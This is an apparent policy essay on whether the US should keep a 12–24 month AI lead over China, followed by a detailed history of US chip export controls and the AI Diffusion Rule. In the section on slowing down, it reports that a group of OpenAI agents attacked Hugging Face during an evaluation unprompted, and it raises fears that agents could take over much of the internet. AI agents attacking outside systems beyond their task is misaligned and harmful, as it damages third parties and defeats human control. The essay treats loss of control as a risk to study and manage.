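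The American lead would have to widen a lot to reach 12 months by May 2028, let alone 24. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at "at least several months". If it was six months then, a 12-month lead would require Chinese laboratories to advance at three-quarters of the American pace, covering in two years what took American laboratories 18 months. A 24-month lead would require a quarter of the pace, with Chinese laboratories covering only six months of American progress in the same two years. Tighter enforcement might plausibly achieve the 12-month lead, but the 24-month lead would need Chinese progress to slow drastically just as AI begins to speed up research everywhere.

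### What the lead is for

Part of the purpose is for democracies to reach new AI capabilities first. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model of early 2026, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it to find and combine software flaws. Even a short lead for democracies would have prevented that. Anthropic also wants democracies to write the rules and norms for AI while they are still ahead.

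A second purpose of the lead is to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. In the January essay, Amodei called it untenable to stop AI development altogether, but suggested that denying autocracies chips for a few years would create this buffer. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises the aim as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese laboratories are only just behind, American companies will feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

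A lead could also give the leader bargaining power. Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. In its first scenario, the United States could use the lead to win China's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the lead, to gain leverage and time to manage risks.

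However, a leader that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead, which leaves it with less to bargain with. There is also only weak evidence so far for waiting until the lead is large before talking. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, when Chinese models were apparently still only months behind. The agreement is modest, but it did not require the larger lead that Anthropic proposes.

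### Loss of control and sabotage

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the entente essay within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Tegmark argued that the race to build AI that outperforms people at everything is a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control such a system. Whichever side built it first would lose control of it, and everyone would lose, including the winner, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark proposed that the United States and China each impose strict safety standards on their own companies and build specialised AI tools that people can control. He argued that both countries have reason to impose such standards even if they don't trust each other.

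Amodei accepts that AI could escape control but denies that theory shows it will. He thinks the more pessimistic arguments rest on hidden assumptions, such as that a model will single-mindedly pursue one goal. In his view, actual models are stranger and more varied than that. A lead gives the careful side more time to manage the risk, but this helps only if the problem can be solved within a year or two. Otherwise, the lead only affects which country loses control of its AI. Tegmark's objection is to racing, so it is weaker if the leader slows down, but the 2024 version of the strategy called for scaling quickly.

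Another objection is that rivals would act before the lead was secure. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state about to dominate the world with AI would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system, so those rivals would try to stop it. The rivals could start by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs or attack its data centres' power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff, in which each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage it, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

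They object to attempts to use AI to put another great power permanently at one's mercy, but not to denial in general. They want states to track advanced chips, guard model weights and keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, which is in the great powers' common interest. They also want the United States to stay competitive, partly by making more of its own chips.

MAIM has its own weaknesses as a deterrent. AI capability grows gradually, so a rival may not know when a lead has become intolerable, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Companies can spread their computing across many sites, so an attack might delay them by only a few months. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war the attacker hoped to avoid.

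Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression, but it could instead provoke it, depending on what the follower thinks comes next. A government that expects to catch up in two years can wait, but one that believes its rival's lead will keep growing has more reason to act now, while sabotage can still work. The self-reinforcing cycle in Anthropic's first scenario is the part most attractive to Americans, but it is also the part most likely to alarm Beijing.

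### The restraint problem

A follower would have less reason to attack if it could trust the leader to behave well. Patell and Guest ask whether a leading state can credibly promise restraint. The entente needs such a promise, because it asks adversaries to stop competing in exchange for benefits that the coalition would deliver later. By then the coalition would be stronger, and nobody outside it could force it to keep its promise.

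Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The leader may be sincere and still be unable to reassure anyone, because its government can change and its incentives will change once it is safely ahead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 posed the same problem for the Soviet Union, which would have had to accept controls on its uranium mines before the United States scrapped its bombs.

Amodei's answer relies on rules within democracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand in the January essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He says governments must not use it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. Courts, elections and a free press might enforce these limits at home, but a Chinese official has no vote in American elections and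 would care more about what the United States might do abroad.

Private ownership makes the promise even harder to believe. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu worries about a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply frontier AI openly and cheaply, and says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu works for a competitor, but his complaint applies directly to the incentive Amodei's plan offers, because he doubts that the leader would share.

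A leader can make its promises more believable by giving something up in advance. It could accept foreign inspection of its data centres, or put some of its computing capacity under joint control. Better verification technology would help, because each side could check compliance without trusting the other. All of these options require the leader to give up some secrecy or freedom of action, and its lead shrinks as it gives up more.

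### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026 Amodei changed his emphasis, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a large group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. The attack was direct evidence for the kind of failure Tegmark had warned about, although on a far smaller scale.

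The plan has three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent coordination.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

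Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Whether the lead would survive depends on how much the followers slow down. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would make one year's worth of progress and gain a year of extra time. Chinese laboratories working at full speed would make two years' worth, which would erase a 12-month lead and cut a 24-month lead to 12. If chip shortages held the Chinese laboratories to three-quarters speed, they would make 18 months' worth of progress, leaving 6 months of the shorter lead or 18 of the longer one.

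If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on copying American models, as Anthropic says, an American slowdown might slow them too, without any new controls, because they would have less to copy. But the more they can advance on their own, the more of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down alone. This is why the September essay combined its call for pacing with the older programme of controls. Stan reports that it asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

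In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated in November that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three export-control bills in Congress.

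Many precautions would reduce the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates, such as testing and transparency rules, would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. Amodei's pacing could reduce the lead much more, since its purpose is to delay.

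Few governments liked the idea. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

### A lead or a deal

The Chinese government criticized the combination of pacing and chip controls. The commerce ministry, as quoted by Stan, called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, warning against confrontation and vicious competition and calling for the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, raises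 the more general concern of how to prevent "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion".

Beijing has an obvious interest in persuading others that controls are illegitimate. Anthropic notes that executives at Chinese AI laboratories, unlike officials and state media, openly say that a shortage of chips is holding them back. Some Chinese criticism has also been unfair. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complains that the May paper recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue, but the paper also supports dialogue on safety. China objects to the paper's condition that the dialogue be held from a position of clear American superiority.

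In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept the objection and plan around it. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

China might refuse a simple pacing agreement in which both countries halve their speed, because the gap between their models would stay the same but take the follower longer to cross. A country 12 months behind would need 24 months to reach the leader's present level. Under an agreed ceiling, both countries would stop at a certain capability until they could show that going further was safe, and the follower could catch up in the meantime. China would have more reason to sign, but the United States would have to accept losing its lead, at least up to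 the ceiling.

A threat to restrict trade works only if the United States would relent once China agreed. Amodei's third step, as he restated it in November, combines coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may still slow its laboratories, but they give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement. Amodei could reply that relaxing them would be reckless, because China could buy the chips and then break the agreement. Staged sales and good verification would reduce that risk.

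Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept separate from the wider economic contest, with each side learning what the other fears and how it is managing the danger. Her aim is much smaller than a binding limit on development, which makes it easier to reach without concessions on chips. The two sides can exchange warnings about accidents without weakening their competitive positions. Slowing down would weaken those positions, so a pacing deal would probably have to address chips.

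The United States had not settled the matter by early December 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of chip and compute controls, and presents something in between as more likely. A mixed policy could suit Goldstein and Salib if Washington tied each relaxation to a Chinese commitment on AI. If Washington traded chips for unrelated concessions, it would reduce the lead without getting a slowdown in return.

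## US controls on AI chips since 2022

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan abandoned the policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead and listed computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. In a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, he wrote that the old policy had assumed the American lead would last because China was an imitator that depended on Western technology.

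Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips. Under the old approach, Chinese buyers could have expected better chips every few years as American ones improved. The new rules set a fixed limit, so the gap between the chips Chinese and American buyers could get would grow with each new generation.

### How the rules define a controlled chip

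BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Many AI chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same score for both. If the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a total processing performance of 4,992. Nvidia reduced the A100's transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the same change to the much more powerful H100 and sold that version as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek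 trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by dropping the condition on data exchange. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips that each stayed under the limit and let the customer connect them. A data-centre chip has needed a licence since then if it has

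- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could ship some of these after notifying the government.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 814 square millimetres of silicon. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. Both figures are well below the main tier's limits. In the lower tier, its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 limit, and its density is too low for the alternative test. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without a licence under the 2023 rule.

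The H20 also showed that the formula leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model because the chip must keep reading the model's weights as it produces each word. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster. It counted as a weak chip under the rule, although it was weak only for training.

| Nvidia chip | Year introduced | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
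|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| H20 | 2023 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 2023 rules extended the licence requirement to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, with a presumption that BIS would deny applications. The rules also applied to any company with its headquarters or parent company in one of those places, wherever the company operated.

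### Why the equipment matters too

The October 2022 rules also restricted equipment for making advanced processors and memory, because controls on chips alone would have left China free to buy the machines that make them. Americans needed a licence to help Chinese plants that made such chips. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the other leading equipment suppliers, adopted similar controls in 2023. Without those controls, Chinese plants could have bought much of the equipment outside the United States, just as the availability of foreign products had weakened American encryption controls.

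The most important machine is ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography tool, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses the previous generation of tools and exposes the same layer several times to get finer detail. Huawei put a processor SMIC made this way in a phone in 2023, but the extra steps raise costs and leave more defective chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for a working chip, according to Reuters.

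In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in AI chips, to its export controls. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, made nearly all of it, so its supply also limited Huawei's AI chip production even when the company had enough processors.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence because of its memory and connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chips and discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia sold very few.

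In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. A BIS rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not. In effect, this restored part of the policy that Sullivan had abandoned, because China could buy good chips as long as Americans had better ones.

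The sales came with conditions meant to protect the American lead. The Federal Register (2026) required exporters to show that the sales would not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and applicants had to list any remote users in China and seven other places. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but sending the chips from Taiwan through the United States also let Washington collect a 25% tariff as they came in.

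Few H200 chips were shipped to China at first. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, which suggests he was not the obstacle.

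Sales then rose briefly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

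The reported figures are hard to reconcile. An H200 sells for roughly $30,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the reported 600,000 and closer to the 100,000 that ten buyers would hold at 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales to China, or the stock is much smaller than reported. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200s legally stored there had passed the American controls, and only Beijing was holding them back.

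### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. BIS had restricted part of this practice since November 2023 by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But the rule did not apply if a Malaysian company bought the chips itself, kept them in Malaysia and sold computing time to a Chinese customer over the network, because no chip went to a Chinese company. The New York Times has reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in this way at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

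The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this gap on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or the other listed places. BIS says it is concerned that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. It will judge licence applications case by case.

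Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, counted across a single data centre or several networked to work as one. That is about 760 H200s, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000. A Chinese developer could still use that many to train a model of late-2024 quality without the data centre needing a licence. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 hours to train V3, and because the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP, 760 H200s could do the same job in about five months. To train a 2026 frontier model without a licence, the developer would have to combine many unconnected sites, and training across such sites is slow and difficult.

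The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster says that some of the government's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable, so companies may challenge them.

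A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the shipments, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. The rule also formally repeals most of an earlier scheme that ranked countries by their access to chips.

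The most obvious weak point is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products people see online. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so a data-centre operator would have to monitor what its customers run as well as who they are. Suppliers must also find out who ultimately owns a customer, which is difficult if the owner is hidden behind a shell company.

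The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Together with the reports that the head of BIS was hurrying chip sales to China, this suggests that the administration was divided, so it may reverse its rules again.

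### Bills in Congress

Legislation would make such reversals harder. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by a large majority in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology directly. Existing law gives the agency power over exports and transfers of items, so the November rule controls the supply of chips to a data centre, not their rental. Under the Act, BIS could require a licence for the rental even if the operator needed no more American chips.

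The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring advanced chips to carry a way of verifying their location, so that exporters could learn if a chip sold to Singapore had ended up in Shenzhen. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill in January 2026, soon after Trump allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia has opposed requirements of this kind, and has a large commercial interest in doing so. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

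### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China, and the evidence is weak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP equalled that of about 940,000 H20s. Even the central estimate would have added substantially to China's supply.

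Figures from prosecutions are firmer but much smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. The Financial Times had earlier found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on the H20, or more than 30,000 chips at the same price.

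A developer that relies on smuggled chips needs new shipments every year, plus spare parts and somewhere to install them, whereas a thief needs to copy an AI model's weights only once. In Commey's model of excluded groups looking for a substitute, a group needs to succeed on only one route. With chips, the total quantity that arrives by all routes matters, so closing one large route helps even if others stay open.

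### Chinese chip production

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, about four-fifths of the H200's. If the reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is real, Beijing was holding back more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026 would provide.

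Some of Huawei's output also came from outside China. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, TSMC made more than two million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for companies secretly acting for Huawei. Each 910C contains two, so these would be enough for up to a million chips. Huawei's production figures therefore overstate what China's own factories can make, and Huawei cannot get more dies from TSMC once these run out. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to show that a suspicious order for an advanced chip is harmless, which makes the scheme harder to repeat.

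Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia and may be falling further behind. A December 2025 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would grow over that time, but Nvidia would make more chips and improve them faster. The 2027 figure depends heavily on Chinese factories' problems with defects and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory both continuing.

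### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls generally expect them to work with a delay. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each rule took effect, bought the weakened versions that the rules still allowed, and rented more chips abroad. The shortage should become serious only as those sources run out and US developers move to newer chips. If this is right, Chinese developers would complain of scarcity, save their chips for the most important work, and take longer to produce each new model once the US government closes the remaining routes.

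Critics think the controls speed up the development they are meant to prevent. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, so a ban gives Huawei customers, revenue and engineers who learn to write software for its chips. Scarcity also pushes developers to get more out of each chip. On this view, Chinese production should rise quickly, Chinese models should keep up despite having less compute, and China should eventually turn down American chips even when the US offers them. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which had lost billions of dollars to the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

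There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI clusters and China 15%, though the database covers only a minority of the world's clusters and Chinese companies have become more secretive about theirs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse slow progress or win government help, but these two had little reason to advertise a weakness to customers.

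The rental market moved as supporters of the controls would expect. Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to a report published alongside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The price of renting an Nvidia B300, one of the newest chips, had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Other changes in supply could have caused some of the fall, but the search for new customers suggests that Chinese companies had been renting a lot of capacity and that operators expected to lose them.

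People familiar with the matter also told The Business Times that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. That would set Moonshot back, though by less than it may sound. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average, instead of three. If each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before, the average lag would grow by three months, and the lag just before a release by up to six. The lag would grow more if Moonshot also had to train smaller models.

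Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and chips are not the only cause of the delays. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A person familiar with the matter said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* similarly describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American AI companies.

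Some evidence also supports the critics, who predicted that scarcity would encourage efficiency. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three to four times its size. If so, scarcity may have encouraged that efficiency, although American developers also want smaller, cheaper models. The gap between open-weight and closed models in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests shrank between 2025 and 2026, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Distillation probably explains part of why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips, since a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less compute to reach a given level.

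Beijing's refusal to import H200s in large numbers is harder to interpret. Critics of the controls predicted that China would stop wanting American chips, and its government now limits imports even as Chinese companies face a shortage. But many of the same critics argued that selling the H200 would keep China dependent on Nvidia, and Beijing declined most of the chips. Beijing may have learned from three years of controls not to rely on American supplies, or it may have wanted its own chip industry all along. Anthropic's observation that China's main chip programmes predate the controls supports the second explanation. The controls probably still helped Huawei, because companies that would have ignored Beijing's preferences and bought Nvidia chips had fewer to buy.

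The evidence so far suggests that chip controls slow Chinese developers by months, while giving China's own chipmakers a protected market that will matter more as their factories improve. The next year should show how long the delay can last. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace its next major model would arrive around January 2027, before the deadline for overseas data centres to obtain licences. The following release, due around July 2027, would be a better test of the November rule. If it comes on time, Moonshot has probably found other chips or learned to manage with fewer. If it is late, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing rented chips from that of losing American models to copy.

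## The AI Diffusion Framework: ranking countries and controlling model weights

The controls of 2022 and 2023 left most countries outside China free to buy advanced chips, and Chinese companies gained access to those chips through foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped how many chips others could get. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests the rule may be the most ambitious use of technology as a tool of statecraft in modern history.

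Jake Sullivan, quoted in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world.

### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text, lists 18 allies in the top group: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Companies based there could import chips almost without limit. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would normally refuse their applications. The other countries,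 about 150 by Brookings' count, were in a middle group with capped imports.

A company's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so the Berlin office of an Emirati company did not count as German.

The middle group included Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 16 members of the European Union, among them Poland and Portugal. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that, in Washington's view, these governments had not adopted export controls on chips and computing power like America's. That is a reasonable test of whether chips will be diverted, but it put Poland, a NATO ally, in the same group as countries that American officials suspected of passing chips on. Cyprus, also an EU member, was in the bottom group with North Korea because it was still on the arms-embargo list.

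### What the caps allowed

Each middle country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. At 15,832 for an Nvidia H100, that comes to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

BIS would normally approve applications up to the cap and refuse them after that. The cap was the same for every country in the group, so India got no more than Luxembourg. Because BIS counted performance instead of chips, a country buying only the newer B200 would have reached its limit at about 21,900 chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) notes that chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the cap.

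A country could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. Each buyer could also import a small quantity each year outside the cap. BIS gave the biggest allowance to companies it had vetted. A company from the middle group could apply to become a "national validated end user", with its own quota in each country where it won approval. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these quotas were separate from the national cap.

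| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap after a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

By 2027, a single approved company could therefore have held more than six times its country's basic cap. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the company quotas about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The export regulations thus included a lead of about a year, 16 months before Anthropic proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months.

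To be approved, an applicant had to have no ties to the militaries and intelligence services of embargoed countries, end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and give BIS a list of its customers. It also had to show that it could verify the chips had not been moved, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. Its government also needed an arrangement with the US government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Emirati company G42 as an example of a possible applicant, and describes the higher quotas as an incentive for foreign companies to adopt American standards.

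American and allied cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in the top group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's national cap.

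### The first control on model weights

BIS also created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the 49,900 chips in a basic national cap would need

10^26 / (49,900 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 5.1 million seconds,

or about 59 days. A country could thus have trained a model at the threshold without going over its cap. To prevent this, BIS barred approved companies from training such models outside the top group without permission. It also claimed jurisdiction over controlled weights made anywhere in the world with chips that depended on American technology, which meant nearly all of them. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would all know about this claim or submit to it.

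BIS would normally refuse to let a company based outside the top group have the weights, but the rule expressly permitted that company to use the model over a network. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models went further and restricted use by foreigners.

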